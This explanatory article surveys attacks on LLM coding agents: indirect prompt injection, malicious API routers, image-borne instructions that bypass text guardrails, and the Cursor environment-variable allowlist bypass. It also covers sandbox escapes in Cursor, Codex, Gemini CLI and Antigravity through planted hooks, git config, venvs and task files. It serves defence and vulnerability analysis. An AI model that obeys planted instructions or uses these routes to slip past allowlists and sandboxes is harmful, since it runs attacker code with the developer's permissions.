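# Attacks on LLM agents through execution environments, gateways and images

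## How an agent is built and where text guardrails sit

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model repeatedly chooses an action, other software carries it out, and the model receives the result. The model produces only tokens, the word fragments and symbols that make up text. The other software takes this output and runs the program, edits the file or clicks the button named in it. Of 53 agent projects that the security non-profit OWASP tracks, 28 are coding agents, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026).

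The model operates software through tool calls, which are structured messages that name a tool and its arguments, such as a command for the shell (the program that starts other programs in response to typed commands). The command's effect depends on the execution environment, meaning the shell, its variables, the files, the installed programs, the network and the accessible credentials. Agent traffic often also passes through a gateway, a service between the agent and another system. Many agents also process screenshots using a vision-language model, which accepts both images and text.

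Attackers have targeted all of these parts. A common protection is the text guardrail, a filter or classifier that reads text going into or out of a model and blocks what looks malicious. It can catch an attack only if the attack is text at the point where the guardrail runs, so it helps to follow one task through an agent and note what form the data takes at each step.

### One task in six steps

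Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to find out why a web application's sign-up form has stopped working, fix it, and check the page in a browser.

1. The request. The developer types a sentence. The agent program joins it to a system prompt (the standing instructions of whoever built the agent), descriptions of the available tools and any earlier conversation. All of this is a string. The developer has to trust the agent program and the machine it runs on, since anyone who controls either can change the request before it leaves. Some agents also take requests from a phone app or a browser tab through a control gateway, a service that accepts commands and settings for the agent. Whoever takes over that gateway can give orders in the user's name.

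2. The call to the model. The agent program sends the string to a model provider inside a structured message. Often the message goes first to a model router, a gateway that relays requests to one or more providers. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) lists the usual reasons for using one (managing keys, switching models, saving money, having a fallback) and also cites the discovery of malicious routers that alter tool calls or steal secrets. The mechanics explain why a router can do this. As Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, describe it, the agent's encrypted connection ends at the router. The router checks the caller, picks one of its accounts with a provider, attaches that account's credential and opens a second encrypted connection. Between the two connections the whole message lies in the router as plaintext.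 The developer therefore has to trust the router's operator as well as the provider, and an intruder on the router's host gets the same access.

3. The tool call. The model's response comes back along the same route. In this task it might be a structured message that names the shell tool and gives a command for running the application's tests. The router can change that message too, and Xie and colleagues point out that the agent has no way to tell the provider's exact response from a substitute.

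4. Execution. The agent program takes the command out of the message and hands it to the shell. The shell looks for a program of that name in a list of directories, passes it the current variables and starts it with the user's permissions. What exists now is process state: running programs, open files, network connections. The same command string can have quite different effects on two machines. The developer has to trust the operating system, the shell, the installed programs and the sandbox, if there is one (an execution environment whose access to files, network and other programs the operating system or a virtual machine restricts). Anyone who can change a variable, a configuration file or a package can tamper here, and a flaw in the coding tool Cursor let attackers do so in a way that turned approved commands against the user.

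5. The result. Whatever the command printed returns to the agent program as a string, and the program adds it to the conversation for the next call to the model. It may be a test log, a source file or the text of a web page. The developer has to trust the tool to report faithfully. The content is another matter, because its author may be anybody: a package maintainer, a stranger who filed a bug report, the owner of a website.

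6. The screenshot. To check the repaired page, the model requests a picture of the screen. In Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation of a feature that lets a model operate a desktop, this request is one more tool call. The developer's application captures the display and returns an encoded image file inside the tool result. OpenAI has an equivalent, with handler functions that turn the model's structured requests into clicks, keystrokes and screenshots. The data at this step is pixels. The developer has to trust the browser and the code that captures the screen, but anyone who can place something visible on the page, an advertiser or a commenter for instance, contributes to the picture.

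Steps 2 to 6 repeat until the model returns an answer without a tool call. Not every round includes a screenshot, and one response may contain several actions that together complete a multistep operation. Anthropic therefore warns that applications requiring a person to confirm important actions should ask for confirmation before each one.

Papers differ on how far to trust the model itself. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, treats the model as an untrusted component and makes no assumption about its behaviour. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, counts the model's weights and system prompt among the components whose compromise undermines the whole system, but also treats the model's output as code from an untrusted generator. These views are largely compatible, since an attacker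 who altered the weights would control the agent, but a model with intact weights can still produce a harmful command because of something that entered at step 5.

### Indirect prompt injection

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that the agent will read, so that the agent acts for the attacker. David C's December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it, which requires no access to the system.

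The comparison in that title is with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers can stop SQL injection completely with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's data separately so that the database never interprets the data as a command. A language model receives instructions and data together in a single sequence of tokens and predicts the next token. According to David C, the distinction between instruction and data does not exist at that level.

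Developers put delimiters around outside text and add role markers that label each passage as coming from the system, the user or a tool. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes both as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. One reason is that the markers are also tokens, so an attacker can write imitations of them into a document, as Bhattarai and Vu argue in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026). Nothing in the model's input certifies where a passage came from.

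A provider could strip out forged markers and leave only its genuine ones. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether genuine markers would be enough for a model to tell roles apart. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers for system, user, model reasoning, model answer and tool output, then trained small classifiers to recognise the role from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were the same, only the markers distinguished the roles. They then applied the classifiers to a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and measured how strongly text the model had written as its own reasoning registered as reasoning. The average probability was 85% with the correct markers, 83% with all markers removed, and 85% with the entire conversation wrapped in user markers.

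So the style of the text mattered more than its label, and an attacker can choose only the style. Ye and colleagues also looked at 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data through planted instructions. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the least confusion about roles, as measured by the classifiers, and 70% of the time in the group with the most.

There is a formal version of the problem. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, consider an ideal observer who gets one of the model's internal representations and must say whether it stems from trusted or untrusted text. If both are equally likely, the observer's smallest possible error rate is

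P = ½ (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the two sets of representations differ: 0 if they have the same distribution, 1 if they do not overlap at all. At a distance of 0.9, for example, the best observer still errs 5% of the time. Only a distance of exactly 1 brings the error to zero.

Overlap is certain for the vectors that represent single tokens, because a word such as "write" gets the same vector whoever typed it. Deeper in the model, each token's representation also reflects the surrounding text, including role markers, and Pant and colleagues assume the overlap there instead of deriving it. Their argument depends heavily on this assumption, which the measurements on role confusion make plausible, at least for the models in that study.

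This argument and a similar theorem by Bhattarai and Vu rule out a guarantee against attacks, but only for systems that leave the decision to the model. Neither gives a rate at which attacks succeed, and training may make success rare. Pant and colleagues exempt designs with separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, and designs in which a mechanism outside the model authorises tool calls. Even perfect labels would not settle which instructions an agent may obey, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out, because users often want it to follow instructions it finds along the way, such as the build steps in a project's documentation.

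### The kinds of guardrail and their places in the trace

An input classifier checks what is about to enter the model, and the obvious place for one is step 1. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, part of the documentation for its agent-building toolkit, describes input guardrails that check the user's request. In a chain of agents, these run only for the first agent. The developer can make the model wait for the classifier's result or run both in parallel. Running them in parallel is faster, but the model may already be working when the classifier flags the request.

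A check on the user's request doesn't cover a web page that arrives four steps later. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, therefore has a classifier at step 5 in auto mode, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. This classifier scans file contents, web pages and command output before they reach the model. If something looks like an injection, the classifier leaves the content in place and adds a warning. Anthropic's desktop feature also has classifiers at step 6 that scan screenshots, so not every input classifier is a text guardrail.

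Output classifiers check what the model produces. In OpenAI's toolkit, they run on the final answer, after the loop has ended and every command has run, and can block or redact it before it leaves the system. A provider can also screen the model's response in step 3 before sending it to a router, but this screening cannot detect changes the router makes afterwards.

Between steps 3 and 4 is a better time to check, because the agent program has a specific command and has not yet run it. A tool-call check applies fixed rules. It may compare the tool's name and arguments with an allowlist (a list of commands, destinations or packages that the agent may use without asking) or reject arguments of the wrong type. OpenAI advises developers to put validation next to the tool that causes the side effect, because the checks on an agent's overall input and output do not cover every tool call. However,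 the check examines only the command's text, and the shell may have been configured to do something else with it.

A model-based reviewer sits in the same place but uses a second language model instead of fixed rules. In Claude Code's auto mode, the reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that a persuasive but wrong justification cannot influence the decision, and removes tool results because hostile instructions arrive through them. If a planted sentence leads the agent to upload a file of passwords, the reviewer checks the upload against what the user asked for, without having read that sentence.

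The drawback is that the reviewer lacks the context to determine, for example, whether an identifier in a command came from a query result or the agent made it up. The tool calls are also its only source of information about the machine, so its input doesn't show whether somebody else has changed a variable or program. The reviewer doesn't check file reads or searches. It also skips edits to files inside the project directory, on the grounds that the user can inspect those edits through version control.

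The last kind, human approval, also happens before step 4. When a tool in OpenAI's toolkit requires approval, the run stops and saves its state, and the application resumes from there once a person has accepted or rejected the call. The person usually judges the command string, which is also what the automatic checks receive. People also tire of approving calls, and Anthropic gives this approval fatigue as its reason for building auto mode. Willison (2026) reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that auto mode would become the default for new sessions on most Claude Code plans from 14 August 2026. Many agents also offer an auto-approve mode, which runs tool calls without a person confirming each one, whether or not a reviewer takes that person's place.

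Help Net Security reports a rule of thumb from Meta for agents that work without human approval. Such an agent may be able to read private data, process content that strangers wrote or send information to the outside world, but it should not be able to do more than two of these. If it can do all three, one successful injection is enough to send the data out.

### How an image reaches the model

The screenshot at step 6 goes through several conversions, none of which turns the words on the screen into a string. The first is resizing. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, a guide to how its Claude models handle images, lists two limits for models on the standard resolution tier. No side may exceed 1,568 pixels, and the image may use no more than 1,568 visual tokens, one for each patch of 28 by 28 pixels. A screenshot of 1920 by 1080 pixels therefore shrinks to 1456 by 819. Claude's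 processing then adds empty pixels at the bottom and right until both sides are multiples of 28. This gives 1456 by 840 pixels, or 52 columns and 30 rows of patches, 1,560 in all. Models on the high-resolution tier have a limit of 4,784 visual tokens and can take the same screenshot at full size, as 2,691 patches.

Anthropic's servers handle resizing for most images. But they reject screenshots from the desktop feature that are too large, so the developer's application has to shrink those before sending them. Either way, the image the model processes can differ from the one on the user's screen.

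In the common design of open vision-language models, a trained network called the image encoder next turns the patches into vectors of the same length as those that represent text tokens. A patch of 28 by 28 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, enters the encoder as 2,352 numbers. The image and text vectors then form one sequence, which the same layers process. The model can respond to a sentence shown in the screenshot because training has tied such patterns of pixels to language.

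That sentence does not have to exist as text anywhere in this chain. The image file is sent as a long string of letters and digits, an encoding that lets binary data fit into a text message, but the words on the page do not appear in that string. A text filter at step 6 can therefore read only the accompanying message. Bhattarai and Vu describe the simplest way to exploit this, in which a user sends a harmless sentence asking for help with the assignment in a photo, and the photo contains the request that the filter would have blocked. A developer can add text recognition and pass the recovered words to the filter, but the filter will still miss words that the software fails to read and pictures that mislead without words.

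### Supplying content or controlling a component

Some attackers only supply content, such as a web page, a file in a code repository, a product listing or an image, and wait for an agent to fetch it at step 5 or 6. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes this kind of attacker, who needs neither access to the model's internals nor a prior break-in to any trusted component. The attack works only if the model processes the content and then makes a tool call that serves the attacker. Guardrails on incoming content and on outgoing tool calls may each stop the attack, provided they can read the format it comes in.

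Other attackers control a component the agent relies on: a router, an installed package, or a program in the shell's search path. Such attackers do not need to influence the model. Xie and colleagues assume an honest model, an honest provider and a malicious router operator. The operator can replace a command after the model has produced it. The operator can also copy passwords from the traffic at step 2 without changing anything, so no suspicious text appears. A tool-call check inside the agent program receives the command a router has rewritten and may reject it, but it passes a harmless command that an altered shell later changes at step 4.

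The survey by Dehghantanha lists supply-chain attackers and compromised services separately from malicious content providers, but an attack can involve both positions. Someone who has taken over an email service may use it only to deliver planted instructions. A planted instruction may also lead an agent to change its own variables or configuration files, after which the attacker controls part of the execution environment and needs no further injections.

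Research has covered these routes very unevenly. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviews 85 papers published from 2023 to 2025. About 66% dealt mainly with what it calls the perception layer, which includes prompt injection, jailbreaks and manipulated inputs. Four papers, or 4.7%, dealt with the action layer, which includes tool misuse, code injection and sandbox escapes. These layers do not exactly match the two kinds of attacker, since tool misuse can begin with a planted sentence, but step 4 has clearly received much less study.

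## Cursor: approved commands in an altered shell environment

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in coding agent. *The Agent Security Paradox* (Lisichkin, 2026), a Pillar Security post, describes how text planted in a web page or document could make this agent alter its own shell environment, so that a harmless command the developer then approved would start a program of the attacker's choice. The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-22708 in the CVE list, the public catalogue of disclosed software vulnerabilities. The planted text enters at step 5 of the six steps, and the harm happens at step 4 of a later round.

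### Two checks and the commands that passed both

Cursor users can have the agent ask before every shell command, or they can let some commands run automatically. According to MITRE's official record of the flaw, *Cursor has a Terminal Tool Allowlist Bypass via Environment Variables* (2026), it affects only versions before 2.3 with automatic running and an allowlist switched on. Lisichkin describes two checks, the user's allowlist and a classifier on Cursor's servers that determined whether a command was an executable (a program stored as a file).

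The classifier marked shell built-ins as safe, so Cursor ran them without asking, even with an empty allowlist, which should have produced a prompt for every command. A built-in is a command that the shell carries out itself, without starting another program. The commands that set, change or delete the shell's variables must be built-ins, because a separate program can change only its own copy of the variables.

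Environment variables are named values that can affect how a program behaves. According to UC Irvine's lecture slides *Environment Variables & Attacks*, a new process inherits the variables of the process that started it, so if a variable is changed in the shell, programs the shell starts afterwards also get the changed value.

One variable names the pager, the program that the version-control tool Git uses to display its output. Suppose the agent repairing the sign-up form reads a bug report with a planted instruction to set this variable to another program. The agent does so with a shell built-in, and no approval prompt appears. Later it proposes "git branch", which lists a project's branches. The developer approves, and Git reads the variable and starts the other program. In Lisichkin's demonstration, the other program was the Mac's calculator, but an attacker's program would run with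 the developer's permissions.

### Variants with one approval and with none

Lisichkin calls the pager attack "one-click" because the developer still has to approve the Git command. The label slightly understates the risk, because developers often put Git, Python and similar tools on their allowlist to avoid constant prompts, and then the agent can run the second command without approval too.

A longer version uses three environment variables to run code through Python. The first makes Python load an extra module when it starts, and that module opens a web page. The second sets which program is used as the browser, and the third passes code to that program. After the agent has set all three, running any Python script runs that code.

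Two other variants needed no approval, whatever the allowlist contained. In one, the agent ran a shell built-in with added syntax that appends text to a file. Cursor's check did not detect the file write because it used none of the usual file-writing commands. The text was added to the shell's startup file, so it ran in every new terminal session. The other used a feature of zsh, a common shell, that can run text as code while the shell fills in a variable's value, so the attacker's program started immediately.

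Both variants are parsing failures. The whole attack was in a single command string, and a check that fully parsed shell syntax could have found it. The pager attack is harder to catch than either variant.

### Why the approved command looks harmless

A command's effect depends on the state of the machine, including changes made by earlier commands. A check that receives only the command must give the same verdict in every state. The string "git branch" is identical whether the pager is the usual one or the attacker's, so the check has to allow both or block both. The developer can't distinguish the two cases from the prompt either, even though it shows the command accurately.

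A check might instead catch the earlier command that sets the variable. But developers set variables all the time, for example to select a test database or turn on debugging output. Whether a value is dangerous depends on which programs later read it and what they do with it, which can be very hard to predict. The variable at the start of the Python chain is meant to control warning messages, so someone compiling a list of dangerous settings would probably leave it out.

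A reviewer with access to the agent's previous tool calls, like the one in Claude Code's auto mode, would at least receive both commands, but it would still need to recognise the connection between them. A simpler rule is to ask the user to approve every variable assignment, which brings back some of the prompts that the allowlist was meant to remove.

### The technique before coding agents

The Python chain comes from *Hacking with Environment Variables*, a 2020 blog post by the security company elttam. On a client project, its researchers could set environment variables but could not choose which program ran or control the contents of any file. They looked for variables that would make a scripting language's interpreter run their commands when it started normally. They found ways to do this for Perl, Python, Node.js and PHP, some with extra constraints, but no general way for Ruby.

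Lisichkin overstates how much coding agents changed in arguing that this research posed little practical threat because an attacker needed direct access to the victim's machine and had to carry out each step by hand. elttam's post itself discusses an earlier attack on Kibana, a web-based data tool, in which a software flaw let attackers set variables and so run commands. MITRE's *Subverting Environment Variable Values*, an entry in a catalogue of common attack patterns, covers both direct and indirect modification. So security researchers had long known that variables were dangerous, but coding agents made them much easier to reach, because a sentence in a document can now be enough to make an agent change one.

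Cursor users had run into a related problem even without an attacker. In July 2025, a user reported in the forum post *Agent Bypasses Denylist* that the agent had run a command on the denylist by putting a variable assignment before its name. Backslash Security found other ways around the denylist and recommended using the allowlist instead.

According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-54131* (2025), Cursor versions before 1.3 also let an attacker bypass the allowlist by hiding one command inside another through command substitution, a shell feature that runs the inner command and inserts its output. HiddenLayer's *Allowlist Bypass in Run Terminal Tool Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025) describes a similar bypass using different syntax, which Cursor fixed in version 2.0.

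Lisichkin reported the variable attack on 11 August 2025. In September, Cursor called it a "systemic issue" and said two major initiatives were under way. The fix is in version 2.3. Lisichkin dates the release to January 2026, but Cursor's *Layout Customization and Stability Improvements* presents 2.3 as a holiday release, so some users probably had the fix before the disclosure on 14 January.

An October 2025 version of Cursor's *Agent Security* documentation, written after Lisichkin's report but before the flaw became public, described the allowlist as a best-effort system and not a security control. By May 2026, Cursor had changed the wording to "not a security guarantee".

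Cursor's *LLM Safety and Controls*, a guide for business customers, is less consistent. It counts restrictions on terminal commands among the "hard boundaries", then says that the allowlist isn't a security boundary and should be combined with other controls such as hooks, small programs that a customer can write to inspect each command before it runs. The guide's sample hook blocks Git by searching the command's text, so, like the allowlist, it can't detect an altered pager.

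### Severity scores and known exploitation

Published severity scores for the flaw range from 7.2 to 9.8 out of 10. All use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, but with different versions and inputs. GitHub, which issued the CVE record, gives 7.2 under version 4.0, while Tenable's *CVE-2026-22708* (2026) lists 9.2 under the same version. Both rate the flaw's own properties identically, but GitHub also includes the maturity of known exploits, and its value of "unreported" lowers the score. NVD's *CVE-2026-22708 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, labels the 7.2 as a combined base and threat score and contains no separate NVD assessment.

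Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-22708* and CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-22708* give a score of 9.8 under the older CVSS version 3.1 and rate the attack's complexity as low. GitHub rates the complexity as high and adds that success depends on conditions at the target, which version 3.1 does not score separately. One of those conditions may be that Cursor must be set to run commands automatically with an allowlist. None of the scores measures how often attacks succeed.

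Neither these databases nor Lisichkin reports an attack on Cursor users through this flaw, but the evidence is thin. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, entered "none" for exploitation in the CVE record about 16 minutes after the record was published, on the same day that Lisichkin's post put working demonstrations online. Exploit Intel also lists a 0.07% probability of exploitation within 30 days, a forecast from the statistical model EPSS. An attack would be hard to notice afterwards because the logs would contain mostly ordinary commands.

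### What a parser or a clean environment would have stopped

Lisichkin concludes that the industry should abandon allowlists and let agents run any command inside an isolated environment. In the same post, Lisichkin also recommends carefully curated allowlists as a mitigation, so the advice is not entirely settled. Two narrower remedies can also be compared with isolation.

One fix is a stricter parser, and Cursor took this approach by requiring approval for any command that its server-side parser cannot classify. This stops both the silent assignments and the variants that needed no approval, provided the parser correctly identifies the commands it cannot classify. The developer must still judge the approval prompt, however, and may well accept a request to change a pager.

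Such a parser has to handle many cases, and other products have missed some of them. MITRE's *CVE-2026-44463* (2026) describes the same weakness in the code editor Zed, where an attacker could put a variable assignment directly in front of an allowlisted command. In Warp, another development tool with an agent, a forbidden command could get past the denylist in the same way, according to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-48721*. In September 2026 HiddenLayer disclosed four flaws in the coding agent Mistral Vibe. According to HiddenLayer's *Innovation Hub*, one flaw was that the permission check ignored variable assignments, and another was that it approved shell syntax it could not parse. Cursor now asks for approval in the second case. Better parsing is a reasonable fix for the assignment flaws in all three products, because the assignment and the command were in the same string, but it doesn't help when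 the variable was changed earlier.

The agent program could prevent this by starting every command in a new shell with a fixed set of variables and discarding any changes when the command ended. The altered pager would then be gone before "git branch" ran, even if nobody had recognised the assignment as hostile. Legitimate settings would also be lost, so the agent would have to repeat them in each command.

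This remedy does not stop the zsh variant, which runs its program immediately. An attacker could also add a line to the startup file that restores the hostile settings in each new shell, unless the agent program skips that file or protects it from changes. In one demonstration, Lisichkin replaced the startup file with a version that set the variables again in every session.

The fixed set should also be a list of permitted variables. OpenClaw, an agent that users run on their own machines, instead blocked variables known to be dangerous. OSV's *CVE-2026-43584* (2026) reports that OpenClaw's blocklist missed several variables that can affect how interpreters start.

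### What isolation would have stopped

Isolation does not require anyone to recognise the attack. Docker's *AI Coding Agent Horror Stories* follows the pager attack through the company's own product, which runs the agent in a small virtual machine with a separate operating-system kernel. Docker has an interest in the outcome, but it is fairly candid that the agent still obeys the planted instruction, the variable changes, and "git branch" starts the attacker's program.

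The attacker's program then has less to steal. The developer's home directory is outside the virtual machine, so the program cannot read the private key file used to log in to other servers. Changes to the startup file disappear when the developer deletes the sandbox, and data can leave only to destinations that the network rules permit. But Docker lets programs in the sandbox use the key through a forwarded connection, so that they can still upload code with Git. The attacker's program can also use the key this way, wherever the network rules allow, but cannot copy it.

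In *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code. Now What?*, a later Pillar post comparing 14 sandbox products, Cohen and Fogel (2026) point out that a sandbox contains an attack but doesn't prevent it, so anything valuable inside remains exposed. Isolation can also fail. In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, Cohen (2026) described a way out of Cursor's sandbox through a settings file in the project.

Before fixing this flaw, Cursor introduced a sandbox for Macs in version 2.0. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* explains that allowlist entries for seemingly harmless commands often permitted more than users wanted, and that the company preferred operating-system restrictions to an extremely detailed list. Sandboxed commands could read the user's files but write only to the project and temporary folders, and they had no network access. Under those rules, the change to the startup file should fail, and the attacker's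 program could read a private key but not send it out directly. Lisichkin nevertheless judged Cursor's first sandbox measures incomplete, saying they covered specific triggers and left the wider problem open.

According to Cursor's *Terminal* documentation from May 2026, allowlisted commands skip the sandbox and run immediately. The commands developers trust most are the most likely to be exempt from the sandbox. If Git is on the list and the altered variable reaches it, the attacker's program starts outside the sandbox with all the developer's permissions.

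Cursor has since moved further towards isolation. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland (2026), in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, reported that sandboxed agents stopped for approval 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, and that a third of requests on supported systems ran in the sandbox. Under the default since May 2026, described in Cursor's *Run Modes*, allowlisted calls still run at once, other shell commands go to the sandbox where possible, and a model-based classifier reviews the rest. The classifier can read files on the user's machine, such as a script that a command would run, but Cursor lists no tool for it to inspect the shell's variables. New users can no longer choose to have Cursor ask every time. Cursor recommends an empty allowlist instead, a setting that shell built-ins could bypass before version 2.3.

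Lisichkin's conclusion holds for commands that can run inside a sandbox. An allowlist adds little protection for them because the sandbox limits the damage whatever the command does. But some commands need the network, credentials or files elsewhere on the machine, so a check must decide which of them may run outside the sandbox. Running those commands in a clean environment would also help, because approving "git push" offers little protection if an earlier command has changed what Git will run.

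## Coding agents in sandboxes: files that outside programs later run

When HiddenLayer reported its allowlist bypass, Cursor recommended using its sandbox on Macs, according to HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2025). In July 2026, however, Pillar Security published seven ways to escape the sandboxes of four coding agents: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In most of them, the agent stayed within its restrictions and wrote a file in the project folder that a program outside the sandbox later ran or loaded.

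On a Mac, these agents usually rely on Seatbelt, Apple's sandboxing mechanism. Lisichkin (2026) explains in *Escaping Antigravity's Allow-Default Seatbelt* that when a process starts, Seatbelt applies a set of rules, called a profile, that limits what the process can request from the kernel (the core of the operating system). The profile largely confines the agent's writes to the project folder, but the editor around the agent has no such profile and reads the same folder with all the user's permissions.

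Many files in that folder have long contained instructions for other software, such as how to build the project or which helper programs to start. Agents can now write these files too, but Cohen points out that developers' tools are built on the assumption that people wrote them and reviewed them in the usual way.

Cohen finds this pattern in almost every case, but by a strict count it fits four of the seven findings. The other three involved a command exempt from the sandbox, a background service and a permissive sandbox profile.

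### Four kinds of file that outside programs run

A hook is a command that an agent program runs automatically at a set moment, such as the end of the agent's turn. For compatibility, Cursor also read hook settings in Claude Code's format from a file in the project. Cohen (2026), in *The hook was already in the workspace*, showed that the sandboxed agent could create this file. When the turn ended, Cursor's hook engine ran the command outside the sandbox with the user's permissions and without an approval prompt. Cohen blames the compatibility feature, arguing that developers who add support for another product's settings tend to protect only their own settings folder.

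NVD's *CVE-2026-48124 Detail* (2026) lists this flaw with a severity of 8.5 out of 10 and a fix in version 3.0.0. It adds that a malicious project could contain the hook file from the start, in which case the attacker needs no prompt injection. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), in *Caught in the Hook*, had already reported such attacks on Claude Code, where the developer only had to copy and open an untrusted repository. Lumia Security found another way to inject hooks into Cursor, through its feature for reviewing other people's code changes.

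Git's configuration is also risky because a repository's settings can name helper programs for Git to start. Cursor's sandbox blocked writes to the configuration file at its usual path. But Git can keep its data in a folder with a different name, and Cohen (2026), in *Git directories do not have to be called .git*, found that Cursor didn't block writes there. The sandboxed agent created such a repository and named a hostile program as the helper that tells Git which files have changed. Cursor's Git extension, which runs outside the sandbox, detected the new repository and checked its status. Git then started the program with the user's permissions.

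Cursor patched this in 3.0.0 as well. This was its second attempt to protect Git's files. According to PolicyLayer's *Cursor Sandbox Escape via Git Hooks*, versions before 2.5 let the agent write to the folder for Git's own hooks.

Other agents have had trouble with the same Git feature. grith, a company that sells a security proxy for coding agents, reports that Francisco Rosales of Manifold Security published eight such findings across seven agents in September 2026. In its own test of a hostile configuration file, grith found that the attacker's program ran even with a widely cited Git protection from 2022 switched on, but not when the calling program cleared the helper setting.

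A Python virtual environment is a project's own copy of the Python interpreter and its packages. Cursor's bundled Python extension automatically runs the interpreter to check its version. In Lisichkin's *The sandbox let me edit a venv, and something else ran it* (2026), the sandboxed agent replaced the interpreter with a script that ran the attacker's commands and then started the real interpreter, so the extension still got the version. The extension ran the script outside the sandbox, with the user's permissions. Blocking writes to folders with the usual virtual environment names would not have stopped the attack, because the extension recognises a virtual environment by its contents. Lisichkin got the same result with folders named as if they held cached data or build output.

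NVD's *CVE-2026-73217 Detail* (2026) lists Cursor 3.1.2 as the fixed version, but Cursor was maintaining two release lines. Backslash Security's *The Three Feeds of Cursor's Security Fixes* (2026) reports that version 3.11 came out on 10 July, four days before the fix. A check that only compares version numbers would pass 3.11 as safe because its number is higher. The flaw had no CVE number until 11 August, so a security team that followed only CVE records would have missed the fix for four weeks.

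The remaining file defines tasks. Antigravity is built on Microsoft's editor, Visual Studio Code, in which a task is a saved command that can run as soon as the project folder opens. Antigravity's file-writing tools could not change several sensitive files in the editor's settings folder, but they could change the task file. In *A time bomb in .vscode*, Lisichkin (2026) had the agent write a task there and turn off the confirmation prompt through a second file. The task would run only after the user restarted the editor and reopened the project, so the last planted instruction was to suggest a restart. After the restart, the editor's task runner ran the command with the user's permissions, outside both the sandbox and Antigravity's stricter Secure Mode.

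### The exempt command, the background service and the permissive profile

The attack on Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line agent, also used Git's configuration, but without having to get past the sandbox. Codex had a built-in list of Git commands that ran without approval and outside the sandbox, on the assumption that they only display information. One of them can also write its output to a file. In *GitPwned*, Fogel (2026) used this command to change the repository's settings so that Git would call a program of the attacker's choice to compare files. The next "git diff", which developers often run to review changes, started that program.

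Fogel reported the flaw on 7 January 2026. OpenAI rated its severity 8.6 and released the fix in version 0.95.0 on 4 February. Codex now inspects the arguments of Git commands and any settings they override, and asks for approval unless the command is read-only, according to *WS-2026-0013* (2026), an entry in Mend.io's vulnerability database. The flaw has no CVE number.

Docker Desktop, which many developers use to run containers, keeps a privileged service running in the background. Lisichkin (2026) found in *One Docker socket to rule them all* that sandboxed agents in Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI could reach this service if they had network access. They could then have it start a container that could read and change the user's entire home directory, because the sandbox restricted the agent's own process but not the service.

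The three teams responded differently. Cursor fixed the flaw in 3.0.0, and the flaw later received a CVE number, recorded in Rapid7's *CVE-2026-73218*. OpenAI agreed that the behaviour was unintended and paid a reward, but classed the report as informational because Codex denies access to such services unless the user has explicitly allowed it. The Gemini CLI team did not consider the behaviour a bug because its documentation already describes the risks. Cohen's summary marks the finding as fixed, which is accurate only for Cursor.

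One of the seven findings was a flaw in Antigravity's sandbox profile itself, which allowed everything it did not expressly forbid. Lisichkin found a permitted operation that led macOS to start a program outside the sandbox. The escape worked only with Secure Mode off, the terminal sandbox on and commands set to run without asking the user. Secure Mode is on by default, but Lisichkin argues that approval fatigue leads people to let commands run without asking, and that those who switch on the sandbox believe it protects them.

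Cursor's sandbox has also had a critical flaw, described in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-50548* (2026). The agent could choose a command's working directory, and the sandbox then allowed writes there, even outside the project. Cursor fixed this in version 3.0. According to Fogel, an earlier Codex flaw had much the same cause. Agents do sometimes get past a sandbox's own rules, but most of Pillar's findings needed no such flaw.

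### The dispute over severity

Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid but downgraded them. Cohen quotes Google's explanation that the flaws are difficult to exploit because they require social engineering or a user who trusts a repository containing an indirect prompt injection. Google did not patch either flaw, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*.

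Google's argument has some merit. The planted text has to reach the agent, the model has to follow it, and in the attack through the task file the user also has to restart the editor. Bugcrowd, which screens vulnerability reports for OpenAI, could not reproduce the Codex attack at first because the model refused the planted instruction. In its assessment of the Cursor hook flaw, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2026-48124* (2026), CISA rates the possible technical impact as total but records no known exploitation and judges that attackers cannot automate the attack.

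Pillar's demonstrations do not show how often a model would comply. Several put the instructions directly into the user's prompt, and the program they start is usually the calculator. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* notes that many models will refuse to load a script from the internet but will run a harmless program such as a calculator. An attacker trying to steal passwords might therefore meet more refusals than Pillar did.

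But Embrace The Red also regards refusals as suggestions rather than a security boundary, and Fogel makes the same argument about Codex. A model's response can vary from one run to the next, and Fogel imagines a model that refuses nine times and complies on the tenth. If each attempt independently had a one in ten chance of success, an attacker would have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. An attacker who plants text in a popular library may get far more than ten.

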